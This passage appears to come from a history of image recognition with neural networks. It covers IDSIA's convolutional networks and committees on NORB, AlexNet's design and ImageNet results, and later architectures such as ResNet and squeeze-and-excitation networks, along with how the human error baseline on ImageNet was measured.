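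Convolution suits this hardware well because a layer applies the same filter independently at thousands of positions, so the chip can compute them in parallel. In their January 2011 report, Cireşan and colleagues timed one pass through the small NORB training set at 35 minutes on a graphics processor and more than 35 hours on an ordinary one. Five passes were enough, so a network took about three hours to train instead of more than a week. Earlier programs for graphics processors, including Uetz and Behnke's, worked only for network designs that fitted the hardware, but the IDSIA program let the group change the number and size of the layers freely.

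### Max-pooling

The IDSIA networks replaced the averaging step of the 2004 network with max-pooling, the method that Scherer and colleagues had tested on NORB, which keeps only the largest number in each block of a feature map:

$$p_{xy} = \max_{0 \le i,j < k} \; c_{kx+i,\;ky+j}$$

Here $c$ is the feature map, $k$ is the width of a block and $p$ is the resulting smaller map. Suppose a filter that responds to wheels produces the values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0 in a 2×2 block. Their average is 0.25, while max-pooling outputs 0.9. If the wheel moves by a pixel but stays inside the block, max-pooling still outputs 0.9.

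With max-pooling, backpropagation corrects only the unit with the largest value in each block, because slightly changing the others would not affect the output. Cireşan and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" and argue that the other units keep what they have already learned.

The tolerance to movement is limited to the width of a block. The IDSIA experiments on NORB contradicted many researchers' belief that an object's position did not affect convolutional networks.

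### What lowered the error rate on small NORB

The network for small NORB had two convolutional layers with 300 and 500 feature maps, a max-pooling layer after each, and a layer of 500 units on top. These dimensions give the 500-unit layer alone about 6 million weights, nearly 70 times as many as the whole 2004 network. The group trained the network from random weights, without pretraining, and tested two aids.

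One aid was to shift the training images by up to 5% of their width, or almost 5 pixels. The other was a pair of fixed contrast filters, each 21 pixels across, one responding to bright spots on darker surroundings and the other to dark spots on brighter surroundings. The network then received six maps for each pair of pictures, the two originals and two filtered versions of each.

| Small shifts | Contrast filters | Average error on small NORB | Standard deviation | Networks trained |
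|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.86% | 0.55 points | 50 |
| Yes | No | 4.71% | 0.57 points | 50 |
| No | Yes | 3.94% | 0.48 points | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.53% | 0.40 points | 100 |

Without the shifts or the filters, the network did worse than the tiny network of 2004, which had an error rate of 6.6%, so a larger network and faster hardware were not enough on this benchmark. Used alone, the shifts cut the error rate by 40% and the filters cut it by 50%. If these effects were independent, the two together would have reduced the error rate to about 2.4%, close to the measured 2.53%.

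Uetz and Behnke had not tested their shifts and edge maps separately, and the table partly fills that gap, though for a different network. It also qualifies the group's description of its feature extractors as learned and not pre-wired, because the record depended on two contrast filters designed by hand.

The shifts helped even though the toys in small NORB are centred in both the training and test images, probably because the toys differ in outline. The wheels of two trucks, for example, can fall in slightly different places even when both trucks are centred. Rotating, stretching and warping the training images seemed to make results worse. Cireşan and colleagues suggest that such changes suit flat handwritten digits better than photographs of solid objects.

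### One hundred identical networks

The bottom row of the table gives the average error rate of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their error rates ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, a difference of about 480 of the 24,300 test pairs, or half the views of a single toy.

The standard deviation was 0.40 points, so two networks picked at random from the hundred would typically differ by about half a point. The new record was 0.34 points below the old one. If Uetz and Behnke's 2.87% came from a single run, the comparison is weak evidence of which design was better, because roughly one in five of the IDSIA networks would be expected to do worse than 2.87%. Other record claims on NORB that rely on single runs and margins of a few tenths of a point have the same problem.

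The average error of 2.53% has a standard error of 0.04 points, so it is a good measurement of what this method achieves on these 25 test toys, and much more reliable than any one run. Publishing the best run instead would have given a record of 1.72%, a third lower, with no improvement in method. Training a hundred such networks took about 12 days of computing on the graphics processors. It would have taken about two years on one ordinary processor, so few groups could have measured the spread between runs before.

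The spread still leaves out the larger uncertainty about other toys, because all hundred networks saw the same 50.

On CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights gave nearly the same results. Five runs of the best design averaged 19.51% error with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, which is a far smaller share of the error rate than on NORB. The group attributes the difference to NORB being "unusual" in having only five training toys per category. NORB was also the only dataset in the study where the contrast filters helped substantially. On CIFAR-10 they raised the error rate from 20.26% to 21.44%, while small shifts lowered it from 28.87% to 20.26%. A network can apparently learn which contrasts matter from 5,000 different photographs per category, but not as well from five toys.

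The January 2011 report compared networks of different depths on MNIST. A network with two hidden convolutional layers had an error rate of 1.02%, while one with seven hidden layers had an error rate of 0.35%. The seven-layer network also learned faster, with 2.42% error after one pass through the data, compared with 4.71% for a network with four hidden layers. These results were direct evidence against the belief that deep networks are hard to train without pretraining.

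The MNIST results also show how much the choice of network can improve a reported score. Cireşan and colleagues tested the version of each network that did best on the training images, which gave an error of 0.35%. The lowest test error at any point in training was 0.27%. They list both figures but claim 0.35% as their result.

### Committees of networks

In February 2012 the group turned to the jittered-cluttered version of NORB and combined several networks into a committee. The last layer of each network converts its scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

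$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

which makes every probability positive and makes them add up to 1. The committee averages the probabilities for each category and picks the highest. If three networks give "car" a probability of 0.7 and a fourth gives it 0.2, the average is 0.575 and the committee answers "car". Averaging removes mistakes that only a minority of the networks make, so it helps most when the networks fail on different images.

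The previous record error rate on jittered-cluttered NORB was 5.00%, which Cireşan and colleagues credit to Adam Coates and Andrew Ng. They first trained on two of the ten training files, for a fair comparison with earlier work that had used only part of the data.

| Training data | Four single networks | Their average | Committee of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 files (58,320 pairs) | 4.49% to 4.85% | 4.72% | 3.57% |
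| 10 files (291,600 pairs) | 3.18% to 3.73% | 3.40% | 2.70% |

A single network trained on a fifth of the data was barely better than the old record. Using a committee of networks added a further 1.15 points, and training on all the data accounted for most of the remaining improvement. However, the effect of the data can't be cleanly separated from that of network size, because the networks trained on all ten files also had twice as many feature maps per layer. The extra files contain no new toys.

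During training, the program also rotated the images by up to 15 degrees and shifted and resized them by up to 15%. The group had found rotation and resizing harmful on small NORB, but the test toys in the jittered-cluttered version are tilted and resized too. The group chose the limits by trying several on small networks. They do not say which images they scored these trials on, and NORB has no validation set.

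The convolutional network of 2004 had often missed the toy and answered "no object". The 2012 committee did this on only three images in the whole test set, and nearly all of its 1,575 mistakes were about what the toy was. It labelled a car as a truck 774 times and a truck as a car only 22 times. Each test car appears in 1,944 pairs, so one boxy car that looked like a truck in 40% of its pictures would be enough to produce half of all the errors. The group broke the mistakes down only by category, so their figures don't show whether one car was responsible. In 84% of the mistakes, the correct category was the committee's second choice.

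The same approach set records on several other benchmarks.

| Dataset | January 2011, single network design | February 2012, committee | Best result by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small NORB | 2.53% | Not tested | 2.87% |
| Jittered-cluttered NORB | Not tested | 2.70% | 5.00% |
| MNIST | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.51% | 11.21% | 18.50% |
| Traffic signs | Not tested | 0.54% | 1.69% |
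| Chinese characters, from scans | Not tested | 6.5% | 10.01% |
| Chinese characters, from pen movements | Not tested | 5.61% | 7.61% |
| Latin letters, ignoring upper and lower case | Not tested | 7.37% | 13.00% |

The MNIST committee of 35 networks misclassified 23 of the 10,000 digits, close to the human error rate of about 0.2%. The networks were in seven groups of five, and each group was trained on digits stretched to a different width. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error rate of 0.52%, compared with an average of 0.44% for the 35 separate networks, so the gain came from averaging and not from the extra versions of the data. On traffic signs, human testers made twice as many errors as the committee of 25 networks.

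The committee made about half as many errors as its average member on MNIST and 36% fewer on CIFAR-10, but only 21% to 24% fewer on NORB. The NORB committee was smaller, and all its networks received the images in the same form, so there was less to make their predictions differ. They may also have made the same mistakes, such as classifying a particular car as a truck, because they were trained on the same 25 toys.

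### AlexNet, layer by layer

ImageNet is harder than any of these benchmarks, with 1,000 categories and full-colour photographs from the web. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet competition under the team name SuperVision and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Other researchers later named the network AlexNet, after Krizhevsky.

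AlexNet has eight layers with weights. Five are convolutional, and three are fully connected, meaning that each of their units receives every output of the layer below. The layer sizes imply a total of 61 million weights, which the paper rounds to 60 million.

| Layer | What it does | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11×11 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time, then max-pooling | 96 maps, 55×55 | 35,000 |
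| 2 | 256 filters of 5×5, then max-pooling | 256 maps, 27×27 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 384 maps, 13×13 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 384 maps, 13×13 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3×3, then max-pooling | 256 maps, 13×13 | 443,000 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.8 million |
| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
| 8 | Fully connected, with softmax | 1,000 probabilities | 4.1 million |

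The output sizes are those before max-pooling. The convolutional layers hold only 4% of the weights, but removing any one of the middle ones raised top-1 error by about 2 percentage points. Because each filter is applied across the image, the network has 630 million connections but only 60 million weights, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues' slides from the competition's workshop.

The network's input is a 224×224 patch of the colour photograph. The only preparation is to bring every photograph to the same size and subtract the average training image, without contrast filters or edge maps. Training produced filters in the first layer for edges in many directions and for blobs of colour.

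Every layer except the last uses the rectified linear unit, $\max(0,x)$, which Nair and Hinton had tested on NORB. The IDSIA networks used a version of tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the rectified linear unit with tanh in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and the rectified network reached 25% training error six times faster. They write that they could not have experimented with such large networks with the older functions.

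After the first two layers, the network also rescales its outputs. If $a^i_{xy}$ is the output of filter $i$ at one position, the rescaled value is

$$b^i_{xy} = \frac{a^i_{xy}}{\left(2 + 10^{-4}\sum_{j}\left(a^j_{xy}\right)^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

where the sum covers up to five neighbouring filters at the same position, including filter $i$ itself. A strong response from one filter dampens its neighbours. This lowered top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. The network also lets its max-pooling blocks overlap, which lowered top-5 error by another 0.3 points. Scherer and colleagues had found no benefit from overlap on NORB.

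The network was too big for one graphics processor with 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two. Each processor held half the filters, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. They compare this design to the columns of the IDSIA committee, except that the columns in their own network are not independent. The two-processor network had a top-5 error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-processor network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers.

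### Keeping 60 million weights from memorising the data

A network this large can memorize its training images. A label chosen from 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so the labels of 1.2 million images supply roughly 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues relied mainly on data augmentation and dropout to reduce this overfitting.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. The program shrinks each photograph to 256×256 pixels, cuts out a random 224×224 patch and sometimes mirrors it. This gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 possible versions of each photograph, although they overlap so much that they help far less than 2,048 new photographs would. Without the patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The program also varies the colour and brightness of each image at random, in the ways that colours vary most across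 the training set, because lighting doesn't change what an object is. The colour changes lowered top-1 error by more than a percentage point. At test time the program classifies ten patches of each image (the four corners, the centre and their mirror images) and averages the results.

Dropout was the newest technique, introduced that year by Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues. Each time the program processes a training image, it sets the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half. A unit then cannot depend on any particular other unit, so it has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations.

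Dropout can also be understood as a way to combine many networks. Each training step uses a different random half of the units, in effect a different network, and all these networks share their weights. At test time the program uses all the units and halves their outputs, which roughly approximates averaging the predictions of all the possible networks. Training $n$ separate networks takes $n$ times as much computation as training one, while dropout only doubled the number of training steps. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that their network overfit substantially without dropout, but they give no error rate for that case. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list dropout among the techniques that researchers adopted because of the techniques' success on ImageNet.

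Training ran through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, adjusting the weights after every 128 images. It took five to six days on two GTX 580 consumer gaming cards. If each card gave the 60-fold speed-up that the IDSIA group measured, one ordinary processor would have needed about two years.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

In the results ImageNet (2012) published that October, SuperVision's two sets of predictions had top-5 error rates of 15.3% with extra training data and 16.4% with only the data supplied for the competition. The runner-up, the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had 26.2%.

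The other five teams used hand-designed features. Typically, a program with fixed rules described the edges or colours in thousands of small patches of each picture, and another step combined these descriptions into a very long list of numbers, in one case half a million for each type of feature. Training affected only the simple classifiers at the end. The lowest error rates from the second, third and fourth teams were 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so these methods were no longer improving much, although the image sets changed from year to year.

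In 2007, Bengio and LeCun left hand-designed features out of their NORB comparisons. The 2012 competition tested learned features directly against hand-designed ones, using test labels hidden from competitors, and the learned features won clearly. In a later ImageNet analysis, SuperVision did better than ISI in nearly all the categories.

Sources give very different figures for AlexNet's error rate because they describe different versions of it.

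| Top-5 error | What was tested |
|---|---|
| 15.3% | Seven networks, two of them pretrained on all of ImageNet; official 2012 test images |
| 16.4% | Five networks, supplied data only; official 2012 test images |
| 16.6% | One network, pretrained on all of ImageNet; 2012 validation images |
| 17.0% | One network; 2010 test images |
| 18.2% | One network, supplied data only; 2012 validation images |
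| 18.3% | One network, without averaging over ten patches; 2010 test images |

The paper gives the 15.3% in its abstract, so people usually quote that figure. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives both 15.3% for the seven networks and about 18% for one. The abstract on the conference's website gives a top-5 error rate of 18.9% and 500,000 units, while the published paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues gives 17.0% and 650,000. The website probably kept the abstract from an earlier draft.

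Freiesleben and Zezulka put the lead at about 11 percentage points, using the 15.3% error rate. The 16.4% rate gives the fairest comparison with the runner-up, ISI, because both teams then used the same training data and combined several classifiers. This makes the lead 9.8 points, a relative error reduction of 37%. A single network with an error rate of 18.2% was still 8 points ahead of ISI's combination of four classifiers.

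Two of the seven networks behind the 15.3% result were first trained on the extra data, to sort 15 million labelled images into 22,000 categories. In a single network, this supervised pretraining and an extra convolutional layer together lowered top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.6%. Krizhevsky and colleagues used no unsupervised pretraining, though they expected that it would help.

### How much was new

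Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that earlier work had not gone this far because labelled datasets were too small. They name NORB, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10 as examples with only tens of thousands of images. Datasets of that size are enough for simple tasks, they argue, but objects in realistic settings vary so much that recognising them takes far more examples. The hard version of NORB has far more images than that, but few distinct objects. It has only five trucks to learn from, while a typical ImageNet category has more than a thousand different photographs.

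In a new prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that deep networks had simply needed far more labelled data and computation. Many researchers in the 1980s had concluded that training such networks from random weights was too difficult. The three credit the people who developed convolutional networks with much of the success, but call ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. They also recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

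LeCun saw little new in the method. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, quotes an email from that year in which he writes that the whole field was "stunned" by an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. He describes the method as "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". He attributes the team's success to its extremely efficient code for graphics processors, which could train a model in about a week on one machine and left time for eight months of trying out tricks and settings. LeCun had an interest in stressing the method's age because he had developed much of it, but his account agrees with the team's own on the importance of data and computing.

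The paper's measurements support him on the tricks. Rescaling the outputs and overlapping the pooling blocks together lowered top-5 error by 1.5 points. On the 2010 test images, a single network without averaging over patches had an error rate of 18.3%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. If the effects simply add up, the same network would have had an error rate of about 19.8% without those two refinements, and about 21% with half the filters as well, still well ahead of the earlier method. Averaging five networks lowered the error by 1.8 points, more than the two refinements combined, and the IDSIA group had already shown the value of averaging networks.

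The contributions of dropout and the random patches are harder to judge because nobody published an error rate for the full network with one of them removed. The team could not have trained so large a network without them, and dropout was an invention. The rectified unit came from earlier work and mattered mainly because it saved computing time.

No experiment from 2012 separates the effect of the data from that of the hardware, but the results on NORB suggest that neither would have been enough alone. A network with millions of weights on a fast processor did worse than the 2004 network when trained on 25 toys without the help of shifts or filters. On ImageNet, with more than a million photographs, a network with almost no hand-designed help beat the best hand-designed systems, but a single training run would have taken years without graphics processors. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded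 that faster graphics processors and bigger datasets would improve the results without any other change.

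## Deeper networks and the human baseline on ImageNet, 2013 to 2017

After AlexNet's win in 2012, other teams switched to deep convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 ImageNet competition, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. The winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error | Relative reduction from the previous year | Main step |
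|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and two universities | 28.2% | – | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | Large convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | Better-tuned networks of the same kind |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% | Parallel filter sizes, greater depth |
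| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% | Residual connections |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | Combination of existing networks |
| 2017 | WMW (SENet) | 2.25% | 25% | Channel weighting |

Russakovsky and colleagues give the figures up to 2014. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the 2015 figure, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) gives the last two.

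The organisers changed some of the categories in 2011 and 2012, but used the same training photographs and the same 100,000 test photographs from 2012 onwards. Better methods and more computing therefore produced the whole fall in the error rate from 16.4% to 2.25%. Extra data made little difference to the teams that used it. In 2017 one team had an error rate of 2.74% with the supplied photographs and 2.71% with outside data (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*).

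A test set of 100,000 images can separate entries that are very close. Russakovsky and colleagues randomly resampled the test images at least 20,000 times and found that the winner's lead was statistically significant at the 99.9% level in each year from 2012 to 2014. In 2017 the winner led the runner-up by 0.23 percentage points, or about 230 images. The standard error of a 2.25% error rate on 100,000 independent images is about 0.05 points.

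Most of these figures are for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. The best single network of 2015 had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images, while an ensemble of six had 3.57% on the test images.

### Small filters and parallel filters

The 2013 winner, Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, chose their designs using a method he had worked on for visualising what a network's filters respond to. This lowered the winning error by 4.7 points without a new kind of layer.

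In 2014 the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford (VGG) came second with 7.3% error. Its network had up to 19 layers with weights, compared with AlexNet's eight, and used only small 3×3 filters where AlexNet's first layer had 11×11 ones. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, explains why small filters lose nothing. Each output of a 3×3 layer depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. A second 3×3 layer combines three neighbouring outputs, whose patches overlap, so it covers 5 pixels, the same as one 5×5 filter. If every layer takes in and produces $C$ feature maps, the weights needed are

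$$2 \times 3^2 \times C^2 = 18C^2 \quad\text{for the stack, and}\quad 5^2 \times C^2 = 25C^2 \quad\text{for the single layer.}$$

The stack also applies the rectified linear unit twice instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns. But the 19-layer network needs a lot of computation, which He and colleagues put at 19.6 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, about 5,000 times as many as the 2004 NORB network.

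GoogLeNet, from Google, won the 2014 ImageNet classification challenge with a top-5 error of 6.7%. Because an object may fill a photograph or only a corner of it, each of the network's modules applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters to the same input and passes on all the resulting maps together. To reduce computation, 1×1 filters first reduce the number of maps that the larger filters process. Each 1×1 filter computes a weighted sum across the maps at a single position. For example, a 5×5 layer that turns 256 maps into 64 needs 25 × 256 × 64 ≈ 410,000 weights. If 1×1 filters first reduce the 256 maps to 32, the two steps together need about 59,000.

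### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015, between two contests. A network processes its training images in small groups, or batches, of perhaps 256. For each feature map, batch normalization computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the values in the batch, and replaces each value $x$ by

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

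The fraction gives every map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training, so it can use a different scale if that works better.

Birchfield gives the usual explanation, that each weight update in the early layers changes the range of numbers that later layers receive, so the later layers must keep readjusting. Normalizing at every layer holds that range steady and allows larger weight updates. Hu and colleagues add that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change.

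An ensemble of GoogLeNet-style networks with batch normalization reached 4.82% top-5 error on the ImageNet test set, compared with 6.66% for the 2014 winner. The newer networks differed in other ways too, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to batch normalization. Still, the 2015 winner applied it after every convolution, and Freiesleben and Zezulka name it alongside dropout as a technique that spread because it worked on ImageNet.

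### Residual connections

Batch normalization allowed networks with tens of layers to start learning, but Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research then found that adding layers eventually made networks worse. On CIFAR-10 they trained plain networks, which are simple stacks of 3×3 convolutions, with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. The 56-layer network had a higher error rate than the 20-layer one on both the training and test images, so overfitting cannot explain the gap.

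The result is odd because a deeper network can always match a shallower one in principle. If 20 layers of the 56-layer network had the weights of the trained 20-layer network, and the other 36 passed their input through unchanged, the two networks would make the same predictions. Training evidently failed to find this solution or anything as good. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to leave its input unchanged.

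Their remedy was to make doing nothing easy. Let $x$ be the input to a block of two or three layers, and $H(x)$ the output that the block ought to produce. A plain block has to learn $H(x)$ itself. A residual block learns only the difference, $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and a shortcut adds the input back:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

For a block of two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, leaving out the biases,

$$F(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x)$$

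and the network applies the rectified linear unit once more after the addition. Suppose a value of 0.80 enters the block and the best output would be 0.82. The plain block has to reconstruct 0.82 through two layers of weights, while the residual block has to produce only 0.02. If the block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero.

The shortcut has no weights and costs almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks of identical size. (Where a block changes the number of maps, the shortcut fills the gap with zeros or uses a small extra set of weights. The choice changed top-1 error by less than a point.) Their top-1 error rates on the ImageNet validation images were:

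| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcut hardly changed the final error at 18 layers, although the residual network learned faster. At 34 layers, the shortcut lowered the error by 3.5 points. It also lowered the training error, as the explanation predicts.

For still deeper networks, He and colleagues used blocks of three layers. In one such block, 1×1 filters reduce 256 maps to 64, 3×3 filters process the 64, and more 1×1 filters restore the 256. This block has about 70,000 weights, compared with 1.2 million for two 3×3 layers applied to all 256 maps. The 152-layer network built this way needed 11.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, fewer than the 19-layer Oxford network.

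### Why the shortcut helps

Textbooks often attribute the difficulty of training deep networks to vanishing gradients, meaning that the correction shrinks as backpropagation multiplies it by one small slope after another. In Birchfield's example, a 30-layer network of logistic units, the correction at the first layer was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ times that at the last. With shortcuts the ratio was 1.05, because the slope of $F(x) + x$ is $F'(x) + 1$, and the 1 lets the correction pass through.

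He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely explanation for the problem in their own plain networks. These networks used rectified units and batch normalization, and the gradients reaching the early layers had a healthy size. The plain 34-layer network had also learned a good deal, reaching a top-5 error of 10.02%. Tripling the training time did not remove the problem. He and colleagues guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for future work. Birchfield's experiment shows that shortcuts cure vanishing gradients, but He and colleagues measured a different problem.

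The size of the blocks' outputs better supports the researchers' own explanation, that each block makes a small correction to its input. The layers in residual networks generally produced smaller values than the matching layers in plain networks, and the deepest networks produced the smallest.

Shortcuts make deeper networks easier to train but do not always remove the difficulty. In the simplified networks tested for *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.5 without shortcuts and by 1.5 with them. Results for networks with more than 1,000 layers conflict. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 to a training error below 0.1% and reported no difficulty. According to *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020), the original design had a visibly worse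 training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and at 2,000 layers training did not get started. The networks in the 2020 paper used three-layer blocks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### CIFAR-10 after 2012

CIFAR-10 error rates also fell quickly in these years. The table starts with the IDSIA committee's 2012 result.

| Year | Method | Layers | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Committee of convolutional networks | – | 11.21% |
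| 2013 | Maxout network | – | 9.38% |
| 2015 | Highway network | 19 | 7.54% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 110 | 6.43% |

Highway networks also have shortcuts, but with adjustable gates that can close them. The figures for the highway network and ResNet are each the best of several runs. ResNet's five runs averaged 6.61% error, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and the highway network averaged 7.72%, so the gap is about the same for averages as for best runs. He and colleagues also tested a 1,202-layer network, which had 19.4 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in the 110-layer one. Its error was 7.93%, and they attributed this to overfitting, since 50,000 tiny photographs are few for a network of that size.

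ResNet's record error of 6.43% did not last long. By 2020, networks pretrained on much larger collections of photographs had reduced the error to below 1%.

### Combination and channel weighting, 2016 and 2017

The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, came from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. The blogger umbum's *ILSVRC2016 Hikvision팀과 Trimps-Soushen팀의 기법* reproduces the team's description of its entry, which combined several existing designs, including residual networks and descendants of GoogLeNet, and used each model's accuracy in merging the results. The gain over 2015 was 0.6 points, the smallest in the contest's history.

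The 2017 winners, from the Chinese company Momenta and the University of Oxford, added a new component. A convolutional layer may produce 256 feature maps, also called channels, and passes them all on with the same emphasis whatever the photograph shows. Hu and colleagues let the network turn each channel up or down for each image, in three steps. The first, which they call squeeze, averages channel $u_c$ over its $H \times W$ positions to get one number:

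$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} u_c(i,j)$$

The next step, excitation, feeds all these averages through two small layers and the logistic function $\sigma$, which gives every channel a weight between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 z)\big)$$

Finally, the network multiplies each channel by its weight, $\tilde{u}_c = s_c u_c$. Each filter responds only to a patch of the picture, but the averages in $z$ cover the whole picture. If many channels that respond to fur are active, the network can strengthen the channels that help distinguish furry animals from one another. Hu and colleagues found that the weights were similar across categories in early layers but differed strongly in later ones.

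Adding these blocks to a 50-layer residual network increased its computation by 0.26%, training time per batch by 10% and weights by 2.5 million. With them, its accuracy approached that of a 101-layer network, which needs almost twice the computation. This is better evidence for the method than the contest result, because the 2.25% error came from a committee of networks that differed from the 2016 winner in many ways.

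### Who set the human error rate

The figure of about 5% for human error comes mostly from one person. For their 2014 report on the competition, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. Users could scroll or search the list and had to choose five categories. Untrained people did badly, mainly because they did not know that the right category existed, so the report relies on two "expert" annotators who practised first.

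Andrej Karpathy, one of the report's authors, was the annotator with the 5.1% error rate, as newsmode's *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* recounts. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The other annotator practised on 100 and labelled 258. Both averaged about a minute per image but spent several minutes on some dogs, birds and monkeys.

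| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Only the human was right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet was right | 46 | 24 |
| Both were wrong | 30 | 7 |

Karpathy beat GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014, by 26 photographs out of 1,500. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that a lead at least this large would occur by chance 2.2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Their test treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of images. A test that uses only the 118 photographs on which Karpathy and GoogLeNet disagreed gives a probability below 1%, so the lead was probably real. But it is weak evidence about people in general, because the second annotator made twice as many errors as GoogLeNet. About half of the second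 annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

People without practice did worse still. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried Karpathy's web page and had error rates from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were staff and friends of the group, not a random sample, and had no time limit. By that loose standard, AlexNet had already outperformed the median beginner in 2012.

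The two annotators mostly made mistakes on different photographs. Of the 204 photographs that both labelled, both were right on 174 and both were wrong on 5, two of which had wrong labels. Russakovsky and colleagues suggest counting a photograph as correct if either person got it right, which gives an error rate of 2.4%, compared with GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same photographs. This measure favours people, since it allows them up to ten guesses and the network five.

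### What people and networks got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors on Karpathy's 1,500 images by cause, 102 for GoogLeNet and 76 for Karpathy.

| Cause | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects, with no sign of which one counts | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract version | 6 | 0 |
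| Closely related categories, such as dog breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Did not think of the category | – | 18 |
| Too few example pictures to learn from | – | 4 |

Karpathy's errors came mostly from not knowing the categories well enough. They include more than 120 kinds of dog, and a person who sees 13 examples of a breed, all black, may reject a brown one. GoogLeNet had more than a thousand training photographs for a typical category. Its errors were more often failures to see an object, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand, which a person can infer from the hand.

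Networks of this period were also weaker on objects without surface texture, which the makers of NORB had removed with green paint. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result for each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014, and found an average error of 9.5% for untextured objects and 5.4% for objects with a little texture. The hardest categories included "hook" and "water bottle". In the worst category, the best entry got 41% of the images wrong.

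### What "better than human" meant

Networks beat the human error rate of 5.1% early in 2015. A Microsoft network by He and colleagues reached 4.94%, and its paper had "surpassing human-level performance" in the title. Google's networks with batch normalization reached 4.82%. Both results came before ResNet, and He and colleagues list them in the ResNet paper's comparison, although Birchfield calls ResNet the first to beat the human figure.

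Neither early result was clearly better than Karpathy's. His 5.1% error rate on 1,500 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points, several times the difference. ResNet's 3.57% was 1.5 points lower than his, too large a gap to be explained by the choice of test images. From then on, the claim was sound in the narrow sense that networks matched the labels of ImageNet-style photographs more often than one well-practised person did, with five guesses allowed per image.

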